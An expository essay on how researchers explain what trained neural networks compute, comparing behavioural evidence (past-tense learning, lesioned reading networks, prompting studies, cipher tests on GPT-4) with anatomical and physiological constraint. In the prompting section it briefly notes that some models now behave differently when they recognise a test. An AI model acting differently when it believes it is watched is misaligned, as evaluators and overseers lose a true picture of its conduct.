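# Behavioural evidence and neurophysiological constraint in explaining what a trained network computes

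## What it means to explain a trained network, and the two kinds of evidence

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Engineers lay out the units and connections, and a training procedure then adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs are good enough. Because engineers do not write the rules that turn an input into an output, often nobody can explain how the trained network works.

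Researchers can use two kinds of evidence to explain such a system. Behavioural evidence comes from inputs and outputs, and includes the system's answers, errors, response times, course of learning and, if it can talk, what it says about itself. Internal evidence comes from how the system's parts are wired, their recorded activity, and what happens when someone interferes with either. Connectionists, who study cognition through networks of neuron-like units, judge their models mainly by how well they match behaviour. Computational neuroscientists, who model nervous systems mathematically, also require their models to fit anatomy and physiology. Both fields developed around the study of human and animal minds, but researchers face the same choice of evidence when they try to explain how a large language model works.

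### Units, weights and training

A unit holds a single number, its activation. A connection from one unit to another has a weight, positive if the connection is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory, and the sending unit's influence is its activation times that weight. The receiving unit adds up these influences and applies an activation function to the sum, its net input, to get its own activation. The simplest activation function is a step. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the threshold is 0.65, so a net input of 0.7 turns the unit on (activation 1) and a net input of 0.2 leaves it off (activation 0). Most networks use a smoother function, because training depends on knowing how a slight change in a weight would change the output, and with a step, a slight change usually has no effect.

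Some units in a network receive the input, some produce the output, and hidden units lie between them. The units' activations change with each new input, but the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units, stay fixed after training. In *Connectionist models of cognition*, Thomas and McClelland locate a network's knowledge in these weights.

For a network without hidden units, a classic training procedure is the delta rule. It changes the weight from input unit *i* to output unit *u* as follows:

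change in weight = learning rate × (desired activation of *u* − actual activation of *u*) × activation of *i*

If *u* was off but should have been on, *i* was on, and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight increases by 0.1. This formula can't be applied directly to hidden units, because nobody knows in advance what their activations should be. Backpropagation instead works backwards from the output to calculate how much each hidden unit contributed to the total error, then shifts each weight in the direction that would reduce that error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, this is the usual way to train deep neural networks, such as ChatGPT, which have several layers of hidden units.

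A large language model is a deep network, typically with billions of weights. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words and fragments of words), turns each token into a long list of activations, and passes the lists through successive layers. The output is a probability for every token that might come next. During training, backpropagation nudges the weights so that the token that actually came next in a piece of text gets a higher probability. Later rounds of training push the model towards the kind of answers its developers want. To write a paragraph, the model produces one token, adds it to the input and runs again. These calculations allow it to do sums or translate from Portuguese, though no engineer chose the steps.

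### Function, algorithm and mechanism

"How does it do that?" can be a question about the function, the algorithm or the parts. A function is a mapping from inputs to outputs, whatever produces it. Squaring maps 3 to 9. An algorithm is a sequence of steps that turns the input into the output. Colombo and Piccinini, in *The Computational Theory of Mind* (2023), describe squaring a number by multiplying it by itself. Adding up the first *n* odd numbers gives the same answer as multiplying *n* by itself (1 + 3 + 5 = 9), but it is a different algorithm. In the strict sense, an algorithm is a finite recipe that a person could follow mechanically. People use the word more loosely for neural networks, which contain no written recipe.

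A mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so as to produce a phenomenon. Piccinini (2009), in *Computationalism in the Philosophy of Mind*, calls an explanation of behaviour mechanistic when it appeals to the activity and organisation of the system's components. Someone may know that a calculator squares numbers, and that it does so by repeated addition, without knowing which part does the adding.

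The best-known version of this division comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who illustrates it in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982) with a supermarket cash register. The level of computational theory covers what the register computes and why. It adds, because addition fits the rules that shoppers expect: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the bill, and returning an item cancels its price. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the register encodes numbers and combines them, for instance by adding the least significant digits first and carrying. The level of hardware implementation covers the physical system that carries out the algorithm, which could be the register's transistors or a child with a pencil. Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, with a wide choice open at each. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms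 in Cognitive Neuroscience* interprets the computational level as setting out what needs a mechanistic explanation, and the two levels below it as describing the mechanism.

### Two networks for exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is about the smallest problem on which networks can compute the same function by different algorithms. It takes two inputs, *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out in 1969 that a network without hidden units cannot compute it. To see why, suppose the output unit has weights *a* and *b* and comes on when its net input exceeds a threshold *t*. It must stay off for input 00, so *t* is at least 0. It must come on for 10 and 01, so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*. Then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the unit also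 comes on for 11, when it should be off.

So there have to be hidden units, and there is more than one thing they could be doing. For example, networks A and B each have two inputs, two hidden units and one output, and use step functions throughout.

In network A both hidden units receive *x* + *y*. One has a threshold of 0.5 and so computes OR, while the other has a threshold of 1.5 and so computes AND. The output unit receives OR minus AND and has a threshold of 0.5.

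In network B, one hidden unit receives *x* − *y*, so it detects "*x* and not *y*". The other receives *y* − *x* and detects "*y* and not *x*". The output unit receives the sum of their outputs. Every threshold in B is 0.5.

| x | y | A: OR | A: AND | A: output | B: x and not y | B: y and not x | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
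| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Both networks output 0, 1, 1, 0 on the only four possible inputs, so no test of their outputs could distinguish them. They compute the same function by different algorithms. Network A detects whether at least one input is on and cancels the answer if both are. Network B checks separately for each of the two cases where exactly one input is on.

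We now zero the AND unit in A and the "*y* and not *x*" unit in B, so that each sends 0 whatever it receives. Researchers call this an ablation in an artificial network; the counterpart in a brain is a lesion.

| x | y | A and B intact | A without AND | B without "y and not x" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Network A now computes OR and is wrong only on 11, while network B has lost one of its two cases and is wrong only on 01. Zeroing the other hidden unit in each network also distinguishes them. Without its OR unit, A outputs 0 for every input, while B without "*x* and not *y*" outputs 1 only for its remaining case, 01. Before the ablation, a complete record of behaviour fitted both accounts equally well, which philosophers of science call underdetermination.

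Behavioural evidence can still help identify the algorithm. Marr thought that psychophysics, which measures how perception responds to controlled stimuli, bears more directly on the algorithm than anatomy or physiology does. He thought anatomy mainly concerns the hardware, and he urged "extreme caution" in inferring algorithms from physiological findings. Different algorithms fail in different ways when an experimenter pushes them to their limits or gives them too little information. Marr reports that he and Tomaso Poggio were persuaded mostly by psychophysical evidence that the brain does not use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes.

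The toy networks support his point. They give different outputs for inputs of 0.5 and 0.5, which neither was built to handle. The hidden units in A respond only to the sum of the inputs, which is 1, as it is for inputs of 1 and 0, so A outputs 1. The hidden units in B respond only to the difference, which is 0, as it is for inputs of 0 and 0, so B outputs 0. An experimenter who can supply half-strength inputs can therefore tell A from B without looking inside them. But A and B do not compute the same function over this wider range of inputs. The experimenter has found an existing difference in behaviour, and not every pair of algorithms is guaranteed to have one.

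None of this depends on what A is made of. Anyone could build it from transistors, relays or Tinkertoys, the wooden construction set that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman used for a machine that plays tic-tac-toe. Multiple realisability is the thesis that physically different systems can carry out the same function or algorithm. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used it in 1967 to argue against the view that mental states are brain states. Putnam argued that if a silicon-based Martian could be in the same mental state as a human, then that state is defined by its pattern of organisation rather than by its material.

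### Connectionism and computational neuroscience

Connectionists and computational neuroscientists differ mainly on how much of a system's internal workings a model has to get right. According to Colombo and Piccinini, connectionist models are inspired by nervous systems but not constrained by anatomical and physiological findings, whereas neurocomputational models aim to include the relevant anatomical and physiological details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction between connectionist research, which relies primarily on behavioural data, and computational neuroscience, which gives enormous weight to physiological data such as recordings from cells.

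The two camps also disagree about what a unit is. Computational neuroscientists usually treat it as an idealised description of an actual neuron, so they can ask about its firing rate or its tuning curve, which plots how strongly the neuron responds as some feature of the stimulus varies. Connectionists usually mean a neuron-like processing unit and take no stand on which piece of tissue, if any, it corresponds to. In some connectionist models, a single unit stands for a letter or a whole word. Thomas and McClelland, who write as connectionists, say that neural plausibility should not be the main consideration. Proponents of connectionism favour it because they think it gives better theories of cognition.

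Piccinini and Bahar (2013) argue in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* that neural computation is in general neither analog nor digital but a kind of its own. They base this on the physiology of neurons, which signal in trains of spikes that are graded, as continuous signals are, but consist of discrete events. They conclude that theories of cognition that borrow their notion of computation from elsewhere need to be replaced or reinterpreted. If they are right, a modeller who ignores spikes may be wrong about the kind of computation the brain performs as well as its details.

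How much multiple realisability computational neuroscientists give up depends on how much biology their models use. Because these models cite specific neural properties, they do not apply equally well to a sufficiently different silicon creature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the field abandons multiple realisability altogether. That is probably too strong. Piccinini and Scarantino, in *Computation vs. Information Processing*, define computation as the manipulation of medium-independent vehicles, which means that only differences between states along some relevant dimension matter, and any material that can vary in the right way will do. They think spike trains qualify, since mainly the rate of spiking seems to matter. A model that mentions only spike rates could therefore run in silicon, but one that depends on the chemistry of a particular synapse could not.

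According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no sharp line divides the fields. Colombo and Piccinini think the distinction matters less than it did, because most researchers now accept that psychology, neuroscience and computer science have to work together. Piccinini had earlier gone further and called modern connectionism, in its most general form, a platitude, because networks of neurons obviously produce behaviour and the open question is which networks do so and how they are organised.

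Some researchers aim to combine behavioural and neural data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, recall that cognitive scientists in the 1980s used human behaviour to choose between rival computational models, and they hope that biologically plausible AI models can now serve the aims of both cognitive science and computational neuroscience. UC Santa Barbara's *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience (CCN)* describes the exclusive-or problem on a larger scale, in which psychology has many models that make very different assumptions but fit the behavioural data equally well. It therefore requires a model to fit some neural data, such as single-neuron recordings or brain scans, as well as accuracy and response times.

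### From brains to language models

The neuroscientist's vocabulary applies fairly directly to language models. The weights and the layout of the layers are the anatomy, because they determine which parts connect and how strongly. The activations are the physiology, and ablation corresponds to a lesion. Researchers can also overwrite a part's activations on one input with those from another, to test what information the part carries. The data are far better than any neuroscientist's, because a researcher with the model's files can read every weight, record every activation without electrode noise, and undo an ablation by reloading the files. A researcher who can reach the model only through a chat window has little evidence beyond its behaviour.

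The analogy fails in one important respect, because a brain's anatomy is also its hardware, while a language model's weights and activations are separate from the chips it runs on. The same weights on a different make of chip will produce very nearly the same activations. Weights and activations are therefore themselves multiply realisable, and in Marr's scheme they sit above the transistors. A researcher who insists on internal evidence about a language model is asking for the algorithm and the components of the network that carry out its steps, not for the physics of the chips.

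The word "constraint" can also refer here to facts about a brain or to facts about the inside of the system being explained. When a computational neuroscientist models the visual cortex, recordings from the cortex are both, so there is no need to say which makes them relevant. The distinction matters for a language model, because neurophysiological constraint proper is the requirement that a model's parts and activities agree with what is known of a nervous system, which is a different system from the language model. The counterpart of the neuroscientist's cell recordings is a record of the language model's own activations.

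If physiologists found a patch of monkey cortex that computes exclusive-or with OR cells and AND cells, as network A does, that would be excellent evidence about the monkey, but it would change nothing about network B. B would still give 0, 0, 1, 0 with its "*y* and not *x*" unit removed. Applying the finding to B would require a further argument, perhaps that systems facing the same problem under similar pressures tend to settle on the same algorithm.

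Some researchers use a language model as a model *of* the brain, for example to explain how people process sentences. They have good reason to care whether its activations resemble neural recordings, because a bad mismatch would count against it as a theory of human language. But the mismatch would not show that anyone had misdescribed what the language model itself computes.

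## The case for explaining networks from their behaviour

Connectionists who build models from behaviour want to explain the behaviour itself, and don't treat it as a temporary substitute for neural evidence. Behaviour includes much more than correct answers. For example, a child who says "goed" instead of "went" reveals something about how she forms past tenses that the correct form would not. McClelland (1988), in *Connectionist Models and Psychological Evidence*, says that connectionist models have offered new kinds of explanation for basic findings, provided single accounts of results that had seemed unrelated or contradictory, and clarified which evidence bears on basic questions about the mind.

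Suppose a network built on a few general principles learns a task from something like human experience, then makes the errors people make in the same order, treats unfamiliar items as people do, and breaks down as people do after brain damage. Any one of these matches could be due to luck or tuning. The argument is that many matches, including some that nobody had in mind when designing the network, would be hard to explain unless human minds work on similar principles. Its strength therefore depends on how many matches there are and how much of the result the modeller put in by hand.

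### A network that learns the past tense

The most famous model of this kind learns to turn English verbs into their past tenses. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, built it to reproduce three overlapping stages in children's speech. At first children use few past tenses, mostly those of common irregular verbs, such as "came" and "went", and get them right. Later they know many more verbs and start adding "-ed" to irregular verbs they previously got right, producing "comed" or "camed". They can also supply a past tense for an invented verb such as "rick". Finally they use the correct irregular forms again and still add "-ed" to new verbs. Psychologists call this a U-shaped curve because accuracy on irregular verbs falls and then recovers.

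Many psycholinguists took the middle stage as evidence that the child had acquired a rule, stored in the mind but inaccessible to introspection. Rumelhart and McClelland thought a mechanism could produce regular behaviour without containing an explicit rule. A honeycomb is regular because of the forces between balls of wax pressed together, and no part of it contains a description of a hexagon. Their network has no rule for "-ed" and no separate store for exceptions.

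Rumelhart and McClelland first had to turn sounds into activations. One way is to split a word into phonemes, each taken with its neighbours. "Came" then consists of three triples: the start of the word with *k* and the vowel, *k* with the vowel and *m*, and the vowel with *m* and the end of the word. With 35 phonemes there are 35³, or 42,875, possible triples, not counting those at the edges of words. That is too many to give each its own unit, and such specific units would do little to help the network generalise from one verb to a similar one. So Rumelhart and McClelland described each phoneme by a few features and assigned units to triples of features, such as "interrupted consonant, vowel, interrupted consonant". Dropping redundant combinations left 460 units. Each triple of phonemes turns on 16 of them. To speed up generalisation, the modellers also had it turn on most of the units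 for similar feature triples. "Came" and "game" therefore have many active units in common.

The network has 460 input units for the verb's root, 460 output units for its past tense, and a connection from every input unit to every output unit. It has no hidden units, and all the weights start at zero. Each output unit comes on with a probability that depends on how far its net input exceeds its threshold:

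probability of coming on = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net input − threshold)/*T*))

The constant *T* controls how random the responses are. A unit whose net input exceeds its threshold by 3*T* turns on about 95% of the time. Training uses a discrete version of the delta rule, in which each correction changes a weight or a threshold by exactly 1.

Rumelhart and McClelland used a much smaller network, with eight inputs and eight outputs, to show where the U-shape comes from. Every input pattern turns on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular response is to copy the first two and swap 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. Of the 18 possible patterns, only 1-4-7 is an exception, and it stays the same. They first trained the network only on 2-5-8 and 1-4-7, 20 times each. Two patterns aren't enough to make one regular and the other an exception, and the network got each output unit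 right nearly 90% of the time.

They then trained it on all 18 patterns. Seventeen of these favoured swapping 7 and 8, and after 10 rounds the network was wrongly making the swap on the exception too. After 40 rounds it still got the exception wrong more than half the time. But weights change only after mistakes, and once the network made few mistakes on the regular patterns, the exception accounted for a growing share of the corrections. After 500 rounds the network was right nearly all the time. It had learned, lost and recovered an "irregular" response under the same simple training procedure throughout.

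For the full simulation, Rumelhart and McClelland sorted 506 verbs by frequency. They first trained the network on the 10 most common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through the list 10 times. They then added 410 verbs of medium frequency, 334 of them regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times. Performance on the common irregular verbs dropped as soon as they added the new verbs. From about the 11th round to the 30th, forms such as "gived" and "gaved" were together stronger than the correct response. After that the correct forms became stronger, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

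The finer matches are more impressive than the curve itself. Stan Kuczaj had found that younger children mostly make errors like "goed", while errors like "wented" become relatively more common later. The network showed a similar shift. Joan Bybee and Dan Slobin had found that preschoolers regularise irregular verbs like "blow" most often, and verbs like "feel" and "catch" much less. The network's ranking was close to the children's, especially early in the second phase of training, though it put some classes of verb in the wrong place. Bybee and Slobin had suggested that "blew" is hard because a child may not realise that it belongs with "blow". That can't be the reason in the network, which always received the two forms as a pair. Rumelhart and McClelland used the simulation to propose a rival explanation for the children's errors, that "blew" departs from the general pattern in a way few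 other verbs share, whereas "felt" ends in *t*, as many regular past tenses do.

The network did less well on 86 verbs it had not been trained on. It produced "wept" and "clung" as possible past tenses of "weep" and "cling", which suggests it had learned some of the minor patterns as well as the main one. But the correct form was its only strong response for just 48 of the 72 regular verbs in this group. It produced no strong response for "jump", and one of its candidates for "squat" was "squawked".

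### The dispute over the training schedule

The linguists Steven Pinker and Alan Prince admired the model's precision and thought that theories of child language would improve faster if people held them to the same standard. They also thought the model was wrong. In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), they pointed out that the dip begins exactly when the second set of verbs comes in, which raises the share of regular verbs in training from 20% to 80%. If the modellers had started with regular verbs and then added many irregular ones, the network could just as easily have shown the opposite pattern. On this view, the curve came from the training schedule, and a suitable schedule could have produced almost any curve.

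Rumelhart and McClelland had anticipated some of this and admitted that nobody suddenly starts using regular verbs when talking to a child. But they supposed that children learn past tenses only for verbs they already know well in the present tense, and that the number of these verbs grows explosively at some point. Since the most common verbs are mostly irregular, this growth would add regular ones.

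Pinker and Prince tested this against records of children's speech. They counted the verbs used by three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, at five stages of development, and those used by a fourth child at the one-word stage. About half of the verbs were regular at every stage, and that share didn't rise consistently before the errors began. Nor did a burst of new vocabulary always precede the errors. In the speech that Eve heard while she was over-regularising, irregular verbs occurred about three times as often as regular ones. The plural causes the same difficulty. Few English nouns have irregular plurals, so children never know mostly irregular ones, yet Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings before he first said "foots".

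This is a good objection because it accepts the method. Pinker and Prince use one set of behavioural data, the children's vocabularies, to argue that a match with another set proves little, and they do not ask for recordings from neurons. Their own account has two mechanisms, one that memorises irregular forms and one that applies a rule. Pinker later developed it with Gary Marcus and others in *Overregularization in language acquisition*. They propose that a remembered irregular form normally blocks the rule, so when a child fails to recall "went", the rule applies and she says "goed". They found no period in which such errors outnumber correct forms, and no sign that the errors depend on growth in the number or proportion of regular verbs the child hears or knows.

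The connectionists replied with better networks. Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman showed in 1991 that a network trained on a fixed set of verbs could produce U-shaped learning, so a sudden change in the input is not essential. In *From rote learning to system building* (1993), they enlarged the training set gradually, and their network still moved from memorising single verbs to treating them systematically. According to Cottrell and colleagues, the 1991 network never fully mastered the past tense, but the 1993 network reached an acceptable level.

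That refutes the claim that only an artificial jump could produce the curve, but it doesn't fully answer Pinker and Prince. The change in the 1993 network depended on how many regular and irregular verbs were in its training set, and Marcus and his colleagues looked for that kind of dependence in children and did not find it.

Thomas and McClelland count the abrupt schedule and the poor generalisation among the stronger criticisms of the original model. Both sides have since revised their theories. Later connectionist models use a verb's meaning as well as its sound, and the rival two-mechanism account now allows memory to hold some regular forms too. Each side says it can explain the available evidence, though Thomas and McClelland note that nobody has implemented the two-mechanism account as a working program. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, thought it unclear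 who had won. The behavioural evidence discredited one training schedule and forced changes in both theories, but it did not show whether children use one mechanism or two.

### Damage as a behavioural test

Brain damage gives a modeller more behaviour to match. People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain injury, make an odd mixture of errors of meaning, such as reading CAT as "dog", and visual errors, such as reading CAT as "cot". One natural explanation is that these patients have two injuries, one to the system that recognises letters and one to the system that holds meanings.

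Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice offered a simpler explanation in 1991. They trained a network to map the letters of a word to a pattern of activation that represented its meaning, then damaged it by removing units or disturbing connections. Damage in a single place was enough to produce both kinds of error, even though they hadn't trained the network to make either.

The explanation depends on attractors. In a network whose units feed back on one another, activity changes over time and settles into a stable pattern, called an attractor. An attractor's basin is the set of starting patterns that lead to it. In the reading network, each attractor is the meaning of a word. Words with similar spellings tend to give the network similar starting patterns, and words with similar meanings have attractors close together. Damage shifts the boundaries between basins, so a starting pattern for CAT may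 then fall into the basin for "cot", which has a similar starting pattern, or the basin for "dog", which has a similar meaning.

In 1993, David Plaut and Shallice tested how much of this depended on Hinton and Shallice's design choices by changing one aspect at a time. They varied the number and arrangement of the units, the training procedure and the way of scoring responses. The mixture of errors persisted through almost all of these changes, and the successful versions all had attractors for word meanings. This partly answers the charge that a modeller can get any result by adjusting the details. Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, uses Plaut and Shallice's work as an example of how to learn something from a model.

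Their networks also cast doubt on a standard way of inferring the structure of the mind from patients. Neuropsychologists call it a double dissociation when one patient can do task X but not Y and another can do Y but not X. They have often concluded that the two tasks depend on separate modules, since damage to a single shared system would seem to affect whichever task is harder. For example, some patients read concrete words such as "chair" better than abstract words such as "truth", and a few show the opposite pattern.

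Plaut and Shallice produced both patterns by damaging a network that had no module for either kind of word. They gave concrete words more features of meaning than abstract ones, so concrete words benefited more from the "clean-up" connections, which pull an approximate meaning towards the nearest attractor. Damage between the letters and the meanings hurt abstract words more, because clean-up could often recover the meanings of concrete ones. Severe damage to the clean-up connections hurt concrete words more, because they depended more on clean-up. Plaut called this "double dissociation without modularity" in the title of a 1995 paper. Likewise, if ablating different parts of a language model impairs two abilities separately, that does not show that the model has a module for each.

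In these studies the modellers damaged a network, but their evidence about the patients was still behavioural. They compared the network's errors with the patients' and did not need to know which neurons a patient had lost. They also did not claim that the network's layers matched areas of the cortex.

### Whether a matching network is a theory

McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, argues that even a network that matches the human learning curve, errors and effects of damage is not a theory of human cognition, or even a simulation of such a theory, though it may help somebody develop one. A trained network has many properties, and its success does not show which of them matter. That success might depend on the principle the modeller cares about, or on the number of hidden units, the learning rate or the way the inputs are coded. A modeller who can't tell which of these matter has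 to explain how the network reads words as well as how people do.

In *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, the psychologist Christopher Green (1998) illustrates a similar worry with an imaginary historian who trains a network to predict political revolutions. The network takes in facts about the economy and public morale, passes them through 72 hidden units and predicts the outcomes very well. Green thinks the historian has learned very little about revolutions, because nobody can say what the 72 units stand for, and 71 might have done just as well. By contrast, the boxes labelled "short-term store" and "long-term store" in an older theory of memory each had a job, and an experimenter could test whether anything did that job. Green thinks connectionist models can at present qualify as theories only if their units represent actual neurons and obey the principles known to govern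 neurons.

In *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*, Mark Seidenberg (1993) replies to this kind of criticism by distinguishing two uses of connectionism. He accepts that people can use networks as a statistical tool, to implement a theory they already have or to analyse complicated data, but argues that connectionism can also supply a small set of general principles that apply across many domains. A theory that derives the facts about reading from principles that also account for learning verbs would explain those facts, not just describe them.

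Seidenberg and McClelland's 1989 model of word reading illustrates what such a theory claims. According to Goldsmith's summary, the theory holds that the mind has no separate entry for each word, and that a single process pronounces regular, irregular and invented words. It also proposes a link between how common a word is and how much it matters whether its spelling matches its sound. Researchers can test each of these claims without deciding what any particular unit stands for. Goldsmith adds that scientists, not models, put forward theories. The terms of a connectionist theory are notions like "attractor" and "basin", so it is no objection that unit 123 has no function of its own. He also rejects Green's demand for real neurons, arguing that connectionist theories belong at Marr's algorithmic level and that the ideas would be worth pursuing even if they had come from an artificial machine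 rather than the brain.

Seidenberg and Goldsmith have a good answer when a modeller has done the kind of work Plaut and Shallice did, and a weaker one when a modeller has only reported a good fit. Plaut and Shallice compared many networks and described how activity settles inside them, and Goldsmith lists techniques for probing a network's inner workings. His defence therefore drops the demand for neurophysiological constraint but still relies on a good deal of internal evidence about the model. The connectionists relied on behaviour alone only when studying people, for whom it was often the only evidence they had.

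### Prompting as behavioural science

With a large language model there is no such comparison to make, because the network is itself what needs explaining, rather than a stand-in for a person. Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that researchers should treat the model as a new kind of organism, trained rather than programmed, and that prompting is the behavioural science of that organism. They use "prompting" to mean giving a model natural language and observing what it does, including the text it produces and the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs.

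They think prompting has a bad reputation because people confuse prompt engineering with prompt science. In prompt engineering, someone searches for the wording that gets the best score from a particular model on a particular task, often by trial and error and without trying to find out why it works. The result might be that one prompt scores 83%. In prompt science, a researcher varies the input to discover or confirm regularities in what the model does. This may begin with open-ended exploration, but it should lead to structured studies that test a hypothesis. For example, a researcher might claim that asking for intermediate steps improves accuracy on arithmetic problems, which other people can test on other problems and models.

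Holtzman and Tan begin their case with discoveries that came from studying models' behaviour. Researchers found by prompting that a language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. They also found that it gets more mathematics problems right when the prompt includes "let's think step by step", and that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot work out that B is A. Developers later built step-by-step reasoning into the training of models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Holtzman and Tan say that work on the insides of models, by contrast, has mostly confirmed hypotheses that people already had.

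The record is impressive, though Holtzman and Tan stretch it in places. They include Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. The prompts matter there, but developers then train the model on the revised answers, which changes its weights. Discovering a regularity in behaviour is also not enough to explain it. The step-by-step prompt revealed such a regularity, but the text that the model writes may not be a faithful account of how it reached its answer. Holtzman and Tan themselves cite a later finding that models can benefit from extra computation without "thinking" out loud.

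Holtzman and Tan also argue that language is the right level of description. A language model learned from text and produces text, so the concepts that organise its behaviour are likely to resemble those that organise language. A researcher can test whether it gives different advice to a worried customer and an angry one without first finding "worried" among billions of weights. Holtzman and Tan compare this to meeting an intelligent alien species, where a card game might teach us things that we would struggle to learn by dissection. Studying behaviour also works on the largest models, whereas reverse-engineering them is slow and expensive.

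Holtzman and Tan think prompting is best suited to Marr's computational level, which concerns what a system does and why. They assign the implementation level to methods that examine a network's internals, and say that the two approaches meet at the algorithmic level. They concede that internal methods are better at detecting small differences in how networks process the same input. They argue that the approaches complement each other, much as behavioural psychology and cognitive neuroscience do, and that researchers have undervalued prompting.

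Proponents also argue that claims about behaviour are falsifiable. A model's output probabilities are as objective as its weights, and an experimenter can ask the same model the same question a thousand times with one word changed, which no psychologist can do with a person. Holtzman and Tan add that language models have no observer effects, although some models now behave differently when they recognise a test.

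Critics reply that prompts are brittle, since a trivial change in wording can alter the answer. Holtzman and Tan regard this as useful data. If a comma changes the answer, it carries information for the model, perhaps because of how commas were used in the training text. They are also untroubled by the complaint that an experimenter can keep trying prompts until one works. In their view, a model does nothing without a prompt, so only the model and prompt together have a capability to measure, and if a better prompt gets a better result, the two together can do the task.

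That last answer supports claims about what a model can do better than claims about what it cannot do. If one prompt reliably gets a model to decode a cipher, the model can decode it with that prompt, but if a hundred prompts fail, another might still work. A claim that a model cannot do something therefore needs support beyond a list of failures, such as a reason to expect them.

### Predicting failures from the training objective

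Thomas McCoy and colleagues supplied such a reason in *Embers of Autoregression*, first released in 2023. The paper starts from the problem that language models are trained to solve, which is predicting the next token in text that is mostly from the internet. A model trained this way should do better when the task is common in such text and when the correct answer is a likely string of words, even for tasks with one definite answer, where probability ought to be irrelevant.

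Shift ciphers can help test whether a model follows a general procedure. To encode a word, you move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, going back to A after Z. With a shift of 3, "cat" becomes "fdw", and with a shift of 13 it becomes "png". To decode, you move the letters back. Someone who knows the procedure can use a shift of 12 as easily as a shift of 13. But people on the internet mostly use shifts of 1, 3 and 13, so a model that depends on what it has often seen should do well on those and badly on the rest.

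McCoy and colleagues found this, as Holtzman and Tan report. The model could use the common shifts, but its performance fell drastically on the others. It could also decode a cipher that it had trouble encoding. This asymmetry fits the same account, because decoding produces ordinary English, while encoding produces strings such as "fdw" that hardly ever occur. The likelihood of the answer also mattered within decoding. GPT-4 recovered 51% of messages when the hidden text was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was improbable.

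The study shows how behaviour can rule out an algorithm. If GPT-4 had been moving every letter back by the required number of places, the size of the shift and the likelihood of the message should not have affected its accuracy so much. The study also explains the pattern of failures in the same way that Rumelhart and McClelland accounted for "blew", by tracing the errors to the statistics of the network's training data. It does not establish what procedure GPT-4 did use, or which parts of the network carried it out.

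The results also corrected the impression left by an earlier study that year, in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues explored an early version of GPT-4 and reported several surprising abilities, such as writing a small 3D game from scratch. Holtzman and Tan present the two studies as stages of one science, in which researchers discover an ability through exploration and then find its limits through controlled variation.

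The cipher scores are now out of date. In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than the earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. It was still more accurate when tasks and answers were probable, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases. Training for reasoning had weakened the effect that the original study predicted, but o1 still showed it.

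## The case for anatomical and physiological constraint

The cipher tests ruled out one algorithm for GPT-4 but left many others possible. Computational neuroscientists expect this whenever researchers rely on behaviour alone. In *What Is Computational Neuroscience?*, Churchland, Koch and Sejnowski (1988) call the space of possible computations "consummately vast" and argue that psychological and engineering considerations do not narrow it nearly enough. They think a modeller who ignores the brain may have fun and even invent something useful, but has a negligible chance of explaining how nervous systems work.

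Asking what design would be sensible doesn't help much either. An engineer building a device to judge depth from two images can start from scratch, but evolution can only modify a working animal, and each change has to fit in with how that animal sees and moves, so the result may be a design no engineer would choose.

Sejnowski, Koch and Churchland (1988), in *Computational Neuroscience*, add that a brain's structure reveals more about its algorithms than a computer's does. A slide rule multiplies 2 by 3 by placing a length proportional to log 2 end to end with one proportional to log 3, making a length proportional to log 6. Someone could work this out by examining the marks on the wood. They would learn much less about what a laptop was doing by examining its processor, because the same processor can run any program. Sejnowski and colleagues think the brain is more like the slide rule in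 this respect, because it is a collection of special-purpose systems.

Their method is to propose a network that could perform some task, build in what anatomists and physiologists know about the relevant part of the brain, and test the network's predictions about both neurons and behaviour. They don't recommend working up from the molecules, because some properties, such as the rhythms that certain circuits produce, belong to the circuit and not to any neuron in it. A complete description of each neuron would miss those properties.

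### What the data can rule out

A wiring diagram rules out any algorithm that needs a signal to pass between two cells with no route between them. It is less useful for confirming an algorithm, because a connection may serve some other task. Knowing the cell types narrows the choice further. In the past-tense network, an input unit could excite one output unit and inhibit another, and training could turn a positive weight negative. Real synapses do not switch between excitation and inhibition like this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as one reason to doubt that brains learn by ordinary backpropagation. A modeller can get round this by adding inhibitory cells, but anatomists can then check whether those cells exist.

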